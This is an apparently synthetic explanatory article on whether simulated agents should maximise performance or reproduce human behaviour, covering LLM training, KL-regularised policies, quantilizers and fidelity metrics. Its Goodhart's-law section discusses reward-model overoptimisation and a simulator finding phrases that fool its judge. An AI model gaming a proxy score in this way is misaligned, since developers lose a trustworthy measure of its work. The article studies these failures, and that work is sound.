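# Performance versus faithfulness to human behaviour in simulated agents

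## What simulated people are used for, and the two standards they can be held to

A simulated agent is a program that acts or answers in place of a person. Social scientists use them in surveys and laboratory games, software companies have them play customers, and developers of self-driving cars put them on virtual streets. Many now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can play almost any role a researcher can describe.

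Suppose a regulator wants to know how talks over a new rule will go, and has five simulated stakeholders bargain over it. The programmer could have each of them play the best available move on every turn. Such an agent would be a good opponent for a lawyer who wants practice, but a poor model of real lawyers, who concede late, misjudge the strength of their position, accept worse terms than they could have had and sometimes fail to reach a deal. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) gives some rates for people. Negotiated rulemaking, the American practice in which an agency has the affected parties bargain over a rule before adopting it, reaches full consensus in roughly a third of proceedings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders reject about 16% of offers on average. An agent that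 cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, which would maximise its payoff but mispredict about one human response in six.

Andric calls an agent meant to find the best or correct action a *solver*, and an agent meant to produce actions as often as people would take them a *sampler*. If 30 in 100 people would refuse a particular offer, a sampler given that offer 100 times should refuse it about 30 times, while a solver should accept it every time. A sampler also has to match how the refusal rate varies with the offer. People refuse stingy offers more often than fair ones, so an agent that refused 16% of all offers at random would match the human average but refuse too few stingy offers and too many fair ones.

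A solver is judged on *performance*, which is how well the agent does at the task itself, measured by payoff, win rate or correctness. A sampler is judged on *behavioural fidelity*, which is how closely the agent's behaviour matches human behaviour at a stated level, such as an average, a distribution or one person's choices. The choice of level matters. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) draws on an experiment in which more than five hundred people at a games festival in Barcelona chose between cooperating and defecting in two-player games with varying payoffs. The original experimenters grouped the players by their habits. About 30% played to stay ahead of the opponent, 21% guarded against the worst outcome, 20% went for the best one, 17% always cooperated, and the remaining 12% followed no identifiable rule.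 An agent that cooperated at random 48% of the time would match the overall rate of cooperation but describe only that last 12%. None of the groups played the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cera Palatsi and colleagues could therefore score the same language models separately against the human records and against the equilibrium.

One agent can meet both standards on tasks that people mostly get right, such as easy arithmetic. The standards conflict where people err or care about something that the payoff leaves out. Choices between gambles are a well-studied example. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices in nearly 10,000 such problems with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (each prize times its probability, added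 up). The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so people lean towards the rule but often depart from it.

Liu and colleagues also point out that people expect others to act more rationally than they actually do. A rational agent can therefore look human to an observer even if it behaves unlike any real person.

### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, treats an instruction as more text to continue instead of following it.

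This training amounts to imitation, and a small calculation shows how close the imitation is. The quantity that training minimises is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Say that in the training text a certain scene, in which someone receives a low offer, ends in "accepted" 70 times in 100 and in "refused" 30 times. A model that gives "accepted" the probability $q$ then has an average loss of

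$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

and the lowest point of that curve is at $q = 0.7$. The loss there is about 0.61. At $q = 0.99$ it is about 1.39, because the model has all but ruled out something that happens three times in ten. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, rest part of their case for simulation on this property: the log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. They compare a language model to a random number generator. If millions of people reported random numbers between 0 and 1 and a model learned from the reports, it would return numbers from all over the range and would not keep answering 0.5.

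So a base model starts out as a sampler of text. The people who write in public are not a cross-section of humanity, and they do not always do what they write. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes and bad arguments from articles and books before a model is trained on them. Horton and colleagues reply that plenty of the text shows people reasoning about real decisions or recording what they bought, which is closer to behaviour than a statement of opinion is. That seems fair for shopping and bargaining, which people write about a lot, but less so for things people do without writing about them.

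Most systems also have a *temperature* setting, which can change the probabilities before the model draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them as they are, but 0.5 turns the 70–30 split above into roughly 84–16, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show too few refusals.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by collecting instructions paired with good responses and training the model to predict the responses. Barolo notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining. The model is still learning to imitate, but now it imitates answers that somebody considers good. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable.

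A *reasoning model* gets further training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A program often scores the model's output during this training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says the program typically checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or whether code passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning models produce and compare several candidate answers in their written reasoning before giving a final one. Many let the user choose how much reasoning to allow.

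*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives the objectives of both training stages: log loss for pretraining and expected reward for reinforcement learning. If "accepted" earns a reward of 1 and "refused" earns 0 in the low-offer example, the expected reward is $q$, the probability of acceptance, which is highest at $q = 1$. An agent that maximises this reward never refuses, even though the thirty refusals in the training text accurately reflected how people behave. This is the main reason to expect the two standards to diverge. Real training is less drastic than the example because developers limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model from its starting point. The method also leaves developers free to choose what to reward. They could reward resemblance to people, but developers of assistants reward helpful and correct answers because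 their customers pay for those.

Post-training also helps simulation. A researcher who wants to simulate a cautious retired farmer needs a model that will follow the instruction to act as one, and Horton and colleagues count this among the reasons simulation works at all. They think reasoning may also help, by letting a model work through how a person with given characteristics would respond. Andric, who is far more worried about what post-training does to a sampler, grants that base models would rarely keep to the format a simulated negotiation requires. Researchers need to measure whether the gain in control outweighs the loss in the spread of responses, and the answer could well differ between tasks.

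### The first proposals

The idea that language models could stand in for people took hold in 2022 and 2023, through papers that are now dated, as are the models they used. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real survey participants and compared its answers on American politics with theirs. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran well-known experiments, including the ultimatum game and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, on simulated participants described by little more than a title and a surname. Horton and colleagues, in a paper dating from 2023, proposed that economists treat a language model as a *Homo silicus*, which they can give money, information and preferences, much as they do with the rational *Homo economicus* of their theories. In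 *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed twenty-five agents in a small virtual town, where telling one agent that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party was enough to get others to pass on invitations and attend.

Aher and colleagues already saw that training models as assistants could conflict with simulating people faithfully. In their hypothetical example, a model that showed no gender differences could not reproduce the ones psychologists have observed.

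### Which use needs which standard

Surveys are the clearest case for fidelity, because an opinion question has no correct answer for an agent to find. One survey that Horton and colleagues take as a starting point described a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from \$15 to \$20 on the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. A faithful set of *synthetic respondents*, simulated agents that answer in place of participants, has to include the roughly 18% who did not, as well as the majority.

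How closely simulated answers need to match human ones depends on how the researcher will use them. Horton and colleagues recommend simulation mainly for pilots, to try out wordings or look for conditions worth testing on people, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a similar role for it in early market research. For trying out a wording, it may be enough that the simulated answers move in the right direction. A power calculation, which tells a researcher how many people to recruit, depends on how widely the answers vary, so if simulated respondents agree with each other too much, the study will be too small. Horton and colleagues also argue for a modest standard, since trained social scientists are themselves poor at forecasting the results of experiments. This is a good argument for using simulation as a source of hunches, but not for replacing participants. *The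 conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that even with the recent GPT 5.4, simulated samples diverge meaningfully from human ones.

In a policy exercise, the agents play ministries, firms or campaign groups, and the planner wants to know what range of outcomes to prepare for. The simulation therefore has to reproduce the outcomes of whole exchanges faithfully, including how often talks fail, and realistic individual replies do not guarantee this. The agents also need some competence, because the people they represent are professionals who have read the draft rule. An agent that cannot understand the rule is unfaithful to them, and so is one that never makes mistakes.

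A *user simulator* plays the customer when a company tests or trains an AI assistant. Real customers leave out the order number, change their minds halfway and lose patience, so a simulator that is always articulate and patient makes the test too easy. But if the test calls for a refund on one item and the simulator asks for a refund on two, the assistant may fail because of the simulator's mistake. A user simulator therefore needs to perform well at following its instructions and be faithful to human behaviour in everything else.

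Teaching software also needs simulated people who are believably ignorant. Aher and colleagues found that most of the participants simulated by some of the newer models of the time knew the melting point of aluminium exactly, and they warned that a science tutor that assumed its pupils knew this much would teach badly. They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old guesses how long it would take to get to the moon. The girl in the story divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours and converts that to 166 days. The arithmetic is correct, which makes her unconvincing as a five-year-old.

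The right standard for a game opponent depends on who is playing. Park and colleagues cite AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that reached superhuman strength at the video games StarCraft and Dota 2, and observe that such success has come mostly in contests with a clear reward to maximise. A professional preparing for a tournament may want an opponent that strong. Characters in a game's world need to be believable, and a designer who uses agents to test whether a level is too hard needs them to fail where players fail. A learner's practice partner has to be good enough to punish mistakes, but also make the mistakes that people of a similar level make. A strong chess program weakened with random blunders loses about as often as a club player, but it makes mistakes that no club player would make.

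Simulated drivers in traffic simulations have to meet both standards. Developers test driving software among simulated cars, and if those cars always keep a safe distance and never hesitate at a junction, the software will not be tested in the situations where human drivers cause trouble. But simulated drivers who collide every few minutes are also unrealistic, because people seldom crash. A faithful agent has to drive well nearly all the time and occasionally make the kinds of mistakes people make.

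## How optimisation pulls behaviour away from the human distribution

The simulated driver needs competence and some human error, and a formula from reinforcement learning lets a programmer set the balance. It starts from a *human reference policy*, a model of what people do that a researcher fits to records of human behaviour. Write $\tau(a)$ for the probability that this model gives to an action $a$, $\pi(a)$ for the agent's probability of taking it, and $u(a)$ for its payoff. The programmer looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

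$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The sum on the left is the expected payoff. The *KL divergence* measures how far the agent's distribution departs from the human one. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the agent puts more probability on actions that people seldom take. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the human distribution, in units of payoff per nat. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this objective in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to build agents for the board game Diplomacy.

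The penalty is the only term in $J$ that gives the agent a reason to spread its choices across actions. Without it, the agent would always take the action with the highest reward, just as the reward-maximising agent in the low-offer example never refused.

The solution takes two lines. Define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $u(a)$ and substituting it into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with payoff, and rescales. If one action pays $\lambda$ more than another, its odds against that other action rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. When $\lambda$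 is very large the factors are all close to 1 and the agent behaves like the human model. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the agent settles on the best action among those that people ever take. An action with $\tau(a)=0$ stays at zero however well it pays.

Suppose people choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the payoffs are 1, 2 and 4. They earn 1.9 on average.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected payoff | KL from people (nats) |
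|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0 |
| $\lambda=10$ | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.04 | 0.007 |
| $\lambda=2$ | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.967 | 3.93 | 1.43 |
| Pure optimisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.61 |

The first gains in payoff add little divergence from the human distribution. Moving from human behaviour to $\lambda=10$ raises payoff by 0.14 and adds 0.007 nats of divergence, while the last 0.07 of payoff adds about 0.18 nats. This is because, close to the human distribution, the gain grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and the divergence in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. But even a small divergence can include an error that matters. At $\lambda=2$, the share choosing A, the most popular human choice, has fallen from a half to about a quarter, which would be a large error in a survey.

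The direction of the divergence also matters. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$ weights each action by how often the *agent* takes it, so human actions that the agent has dropped hardly count. Pure optimisation therefore scores only 1.61 nats, even though it never does what 80% of people do. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\pi)$, would be infinite. Jacob and colleagues note that the tree search common in chess programs implicitly uses the reverse form, and that the choice made little difference for their purposes. The choice probably matters more when a simulation is run to study the rare members of a population.

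The same formula covers sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a negotiation, with the payoff $u(a)$ replaced by the action's long-run value, which includes the later payoffs and penalties that follow from it. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that alternating between estimating these values and updating the policy converges to the best policy if there are finitely many possible actions.

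Jacob and colleagues also prove that the divergence of their algorithm's policy from the reference settles below a bound proportional to $1/\lambda$. But the reference is only a model of people, and it can be wrong. It may miss the planning that skilled people do, in which case moderate optimisation for payoff can make an agent more human, as Jacob and colleagues found in chess and Go. It may also, because of uncertainty, give a small probability to actions no person would take. The penalty for such an action is then finite, and a high enough payoff outweighs it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a deliberately pessimistic imitator as the reference, which rules out any action that a sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator rules out. Sometimes this leaves no action available, and the agent has to stop and ask a person for help.

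### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It ranks the actions by payoff, keeps the highest-payoff fraction $q$ of human behaviour, and samples from that fraction in the human proportions. In the example with $q=0.5$, the top half of human behaviour consists of all the C choices (0.2) and all the B choices (0.3). Rescaling gives C a probability of 0.4, B 0.6 and A zero. The payoff is 2.8 and the divergence is 0.69 nats.

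The KL formula reaches the same payoff of 2.8 at a divergence of only about 0.27 nats, with $\lambda$ near 1.76. To do so it raises C to 0.52, which is 2.6 times the human rate. The quantilizer never more than doubles an action's probability, because rescaling a fraction $q$ multiplies probabilities by at most $1/q$. This cap is what the method is for. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be some harm that the payoff leaves out. Then

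$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\tau(a)\,c(a),$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's policy. If human behaviour carries an average hidden cost of 0.1, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.2, and one with $q=0.1$ at most 1. The programmer does not need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it: a random pick is very likely safe even if nobody can vouch for any single apple. It also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error, or decide how much risk to accept.

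The bound assumes that whatever the payoff leaves out can only do harm, or at least that any hidden benefit has an upper limit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the omitted value has a lower limit but no upper limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

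Carey also tested the method on three computer tasks with deliberately misleading scores, using demonstrations recorded from people. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its training score measured how far it leaned. Fully optimised agents got high training scores but did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers beat them in all three. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The theory assumes exact knowledge of the human distribution, whereas Carey's agents had to learn it from samples.

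Repetition also weakens the bound. An agent that doubles the probability of an action at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions 1,024 times as likely as it is among people. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated games by also assuming that the costs are independent.

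A more basic drawback for simulating people is that the quantilizer limits how much more often the agent takes an action than people do, but not how much less often. In the example, half the population chose A, but the quantilizer never does. The method may suit a practice opponent that should avoid bizarre moves, but it would simulate survey respondents poorly.

### Models of imperfect play

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey introduced *quantal response equilibrium*, a mathematical account of imperfect play in which a player chooses each action with a probability that falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. Jacob and colleagues point out that this is the special case of their formula in which the reference policy is uniform, so that $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. It is called an equilibrium because each player's payoffs depend on what the other players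 do, and those players are imperfect in the same way.

In an ultimatum game with \$10 to split, a responder with $\lambda=1$ who cares only about money accepts an offer of \$1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 73%, because accepting is worth one unit more than refusing. The rate is 88% for \$2 and 95% for \$3. A proposer who expects this earns \$6.58 on average by offering \$1, \$7.05 by offering \$2 and \$6.67 by offering \$3. The best offer is therefore \$2, even though a responder who made no errors would accept any positive sum. In the full equilibrium the proposer makes errors too, and offers \$2 most often but not always.

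In this model, as among people, refusals become rarer as offers improve. But the model treats refusals as mistakes, whereas many people refuse low offers because they resent them. With a uniform reference policy, the model also always chooses a better-paying action more often than a worse-paying one. In the three-action example, people choose A most often even though it pays least, and no positive $\lambda$ reproduces that. Either the payoffs leave out something people care about, or people choose A partly out of habit. A reference policy fitted to human records can capture both.

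*Level-k* models describe a different limitation, the number of steps a person reasons ahead. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects level-0 opponents and picks 33, a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22, and endless reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. *Cognitive hierarchy* models assume instead that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Andric reports that the average depth of human reasoning in these models is about 1.5 steps. If the levels follow the Poisson distribution usual in these models, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player then expects 40% of opponents to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so they expect an average of 40 and their best pick is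 about 27.

An agent that reasons to unlimited depth would pick 0 and usually lose to real people, because the best choice depends on how far the other players reason. Even an agent built only to win needs an accurate model of human limits when it plays against humans.

Raising a language model's temperature generally does not produce the same kind of noise as quantal response, because temperature changes the model's existing probabilities regardless of what is at stake. Suppose the worse option's payoff is 0.5 units lower than the better option's in one decision and 5 units lower in another. A quantal responder with $\lambda=1$ picks the worse option about 38% of the time in the first decision and 0.7% in the second. A language model that gives the better option 99% in both decisions picks the worse option about 9% of the time in both at a temperature of 2. The two kinds of noise match only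 if the model's probabilities already depend on payoffs in the way quantal response specifies.

Temperature also cannot change which action is most likely. An agent optimised with $\lambda=0.5$ chooses C 97% of the time. Raising the temperature moves the probabilities of the three actions closer to a third each, but never makes A the most likely, even though people choose A most often. For similar reasons, Andric expected that changing the temperature would not help, and in a check on simulated negotiations, settings from 0.3 to 1.0 made no difference to how the talks ended.

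### When the payoff is only a proxy

So far $u$ has been a payoff that somebody really wants. A developer who wants a realistic simulated customer can't measure realism directly, and might instead train the agent on a second model's ratings of how human each reply sounds. Such a rating is a *proxy objective*, a measurable score that the developer optimises in place of the real goal. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control, and *Goodhart's law* now covers many failures of this sort. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

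*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from random error alone. If the rating equals true realism plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a reply rated four points above average is on average only two points more realistic. Choosing that reply is still worthwhile, but the expected gain in realism is smaller than the rating suggests.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was reliable. Among ordinary transcripts, replies with a few hesitations may well sound more human, but a reply that hesitates in every clause does not. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to an oversimplified proxy or to a real change in conditions, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for.

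In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In the traditional story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A trained simulator can itself be the adversary if it finds phrases that fool the judge. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and rich enough search space will contain such strategies. It also argues that the four forms tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that works when a researcher picks the best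 of three replies may therefore fail under long training.

Gao and colleagues trained language models to score highly on a learned reward model and used a separate "gold" score to stand for the true objective. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the gold score rose at first and then fell. They did not expect adversarial behaviour, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

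A small change to the three-action example produces the same curve. Suppose there is also an action D that people take one time in a thousand, and C's probability falls to 0.199 so the total stays at 1. The proxy gives D a payoff of 10, but D's true value is 0.

| Policy | Probability of D | Proxy payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.001 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| $\lambda=3$ | 0.014 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
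| $\lambda=2$ | 0.046 | 3.01 | 2.56 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 0.60 | 7.39 | 1.35 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.005 |

The true payoff peaks at about 2.59, with $\lambda$ near 1.7, and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop optimising. The quantilizer does better at $q=0.5$, where it can at most double the probability of D, to 0.002, and its true payoff is 2.79. At $q=0.001$, however, it chooses only D.

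The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, they find only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring cases.

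Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty prevents this. Developers use such a penalty when they train assistants on human feedback, to limit how far the model diverges from the one they started with. The answer depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as $x$ grows.

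The argument works by moving a little probability onto very high scores. Suppose the agent produces outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, which adds at least about 10 to its average score. If scores above $x$ originally had probability $x^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the resulting KL divergence from the reference is about 0.15 nats. The agent could gain at least as much by producing outputs scoring above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Still higher scores can make the divergence arbitrarily small. With an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases. So under heavy-tailed error, some policies get an enormous proxy score while staying almost identical to the reference. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy has practically the same true value as the reference, because a tiny divergence can change the average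 of a light-tailed quantity only slightly.

Sampling from the top-scoring outputs, as a quantilizer does, has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the average without selection as the cut-off rises. The quantilizer's bound on hidden harm still holds, but it does not guarantee any gain in true value.

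Kwa and colleagues need more assumptions for their positive result. If error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. Without independence, this result can fail. They construct a case in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value, but is large for mediocre outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, it favours mediocre outputs whose errors inflate their scores, and the gain in true value disappears.

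They also tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 outputs from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that a policy could exploit without a large increase in KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and both models are small by today's standards.

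Light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are not independent in practice, since outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also be bad. They add that their heavy-tail proof shows only that certain policies exist, and that ordinary training may not find them. A bounded score, such as a realism rating from 1 to 5, rules out the infinite case, but optimising it can still lower the true payoff. In the four-action example, the proxy never exceeded 10, and the true payoff still fell below the human average at $\lambda=1$.

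## Deciding what must match, and measuring it

A developer who distrusts realism ratings can instead compare simulated agents with records of real people, but first has to decide what should match. The target could be the average answer, the distribution of answers, the differences between groups, one individual's choices, the course of behaviour over time, the outcome of an interaction, or the conclusion a study would reach. A simulation can match people in one of these respects and fail in another.

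### Levels of fidelity

If half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, simulated respondents who all answer 3 have the right average, but no real person gave that answer. Published simulations show a milder form of this problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-examined predictions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had made for participants in a collection of survey studies. Across 133 questions, the average simulated answer followed the average human answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but on a typical question the simulated answers spread only 63% as widely as the human ones.

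Even a good match to the whole distribution can hide errors about groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four language models answer questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, as people with given demographics. When the models gave a percentage for each answer, the overall distributions came close to the human ones, but the simulated opinions depended far too much on identity. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but in the most extreme case they explained about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. In at least half of the American comparisons, the models picked the wrong group as the one that held an attitude most strongly. That error would matter to a campaign deciding which voters to address, but not to a pollster who wants only the national figure.

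Individual choices are harder still to match. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers to a question among participants gives people someone else's answers but leaves the average and the distribution unchanged. Shuffling only within demographic groups would also preserve the differences between groups. Of 52 papers they reviewed that used simulated respondents, 35 checked nothing beyond the average, 11 checked the distribution, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers.

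A simulated person's answers must also relate to one another as a real person's do. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) scores this separately by comparing the correlations among eight personality traits and measures of thinking style in simulated and real participants. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), synthetic respondents' answers to related questions tend to correlate more strongly than people's do.

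A simulation can also match how people divide their time but not how often they switch activities. Someone who writes all morning and talks to colleagues all afternoon may spend as long on each as someone who switches between them every ten minutes. Similarly, suppose two negotiators each accept half of all drafts. They both accept a quarter of the drafts if they decide independently, half if they like the same ones, and none if each accepts only what the other rejects. A simulation could therefore match both acceptance rates and still be badly wrong about how often talks succeed.

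Sometimes a researcher cares only about whether a treatment had an effect and how large it was. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, ran the same statistical analysis on human and simulated answers from a survey experiment about how accurate people judge information to be. Several effects went in the same direction in both, but their sizes and the patterns of what strengthened or weakened them varied between models.

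A study planned from simulated answers that vary too little can recruit far too few participants. If a simulation gets the difference between two groups' averages right but the answers within each group spread only 63% as widely as real ones, the effect, measured in standard deviations, looks about 1.6 times its true size. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the researcher would recruit only about 40% of the people required. Simulated respondents can also show effects that people do not. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, they showed a gender difference that was absent from the human sample and reached 0.27 of a human standard deviation on some measures.

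*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists how other teams validated their simulations. One team that simulated auctions compared average effects with laboratory results, checked that the effects had the same sign, and correlated the regression coefficients. Using all three checks makes sense, because coefficients twice the size of the human ones would still correlate perfectly with them.

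### What each measure rewards

Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. Model 1 always answers A. Model 2 answers A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, whichever person it is simulating.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the simulated answer equals the person's. Model 1 scores 50%. Model 2 scores $0.5\times0.4+0.3\times0.4+0.2\times0.2$, or 36%. Even a perfect sampler, which answers 50/30/20, scores 38%. An agent with no information to distinguish one person from another maximises accuracy by always giving the most popular answer.

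*Total variation distance* (TVD) compares the two distributions directly:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|,$$

where $P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ the simulated one. It is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the distributions to match, which is 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.1 for Model 2. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, turn it into a score for their benchmark, which combines 20 datasets of human answers:

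$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. Here $\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)$ is one sixth, so Model 1 scores −200 and Model 2 scores 40. Accuracy and fidelity rank the two models in opposite order.

The table adds three more measures and three more agents. The Wasserstein column assumes that the answers lie in order on a scale.

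| Agent | A/B/C (%) | Accuracy | Log loss | TVD | Wasserstein | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 50/30/20 | 38% | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 100 |
| Model 1 | 100/0/0 | 50% | infinite | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 | −200 |
| Model 2 | 40/40/20 | 36% | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 40 |
| Uniform guess | 33/33/33 | 33% | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Reversed | 20/30/50 | 29% | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −80 |

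*Negative log-likelihood*, the log loss used in pretraining, is infinite for Model 1 because Model 1 assigns zero probability to half of what people do. The figures for Model 2 and the uniform guess look similar because most of the loss comes from disagreement among people, which no agent can predict without personal information. The loss is easier to interpret as an excess over the perfect sampler's 1.03. Hu and colleagues chose TVD over KL divergence partly because KL divergence can also be infinite.

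TVD doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If A, B and C stand for "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", wrongly moving a tenth of the answers from A to B is a smaller error than moving them from A to C, but TVD is 0.1 either way. The *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance, multiplies the share moved by the number of steps, which gives 0.1 and 0.2. It suits ordered scales better than unordered choices such as the name of a party. The result also depends on what the researcher compares. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the predicted distribution to each person's single answer, so concentrated predictions score better. In the example, Model 1's average error is then 0.7 steps and the perfect sampler's is 0.82, so the solver again scores better.

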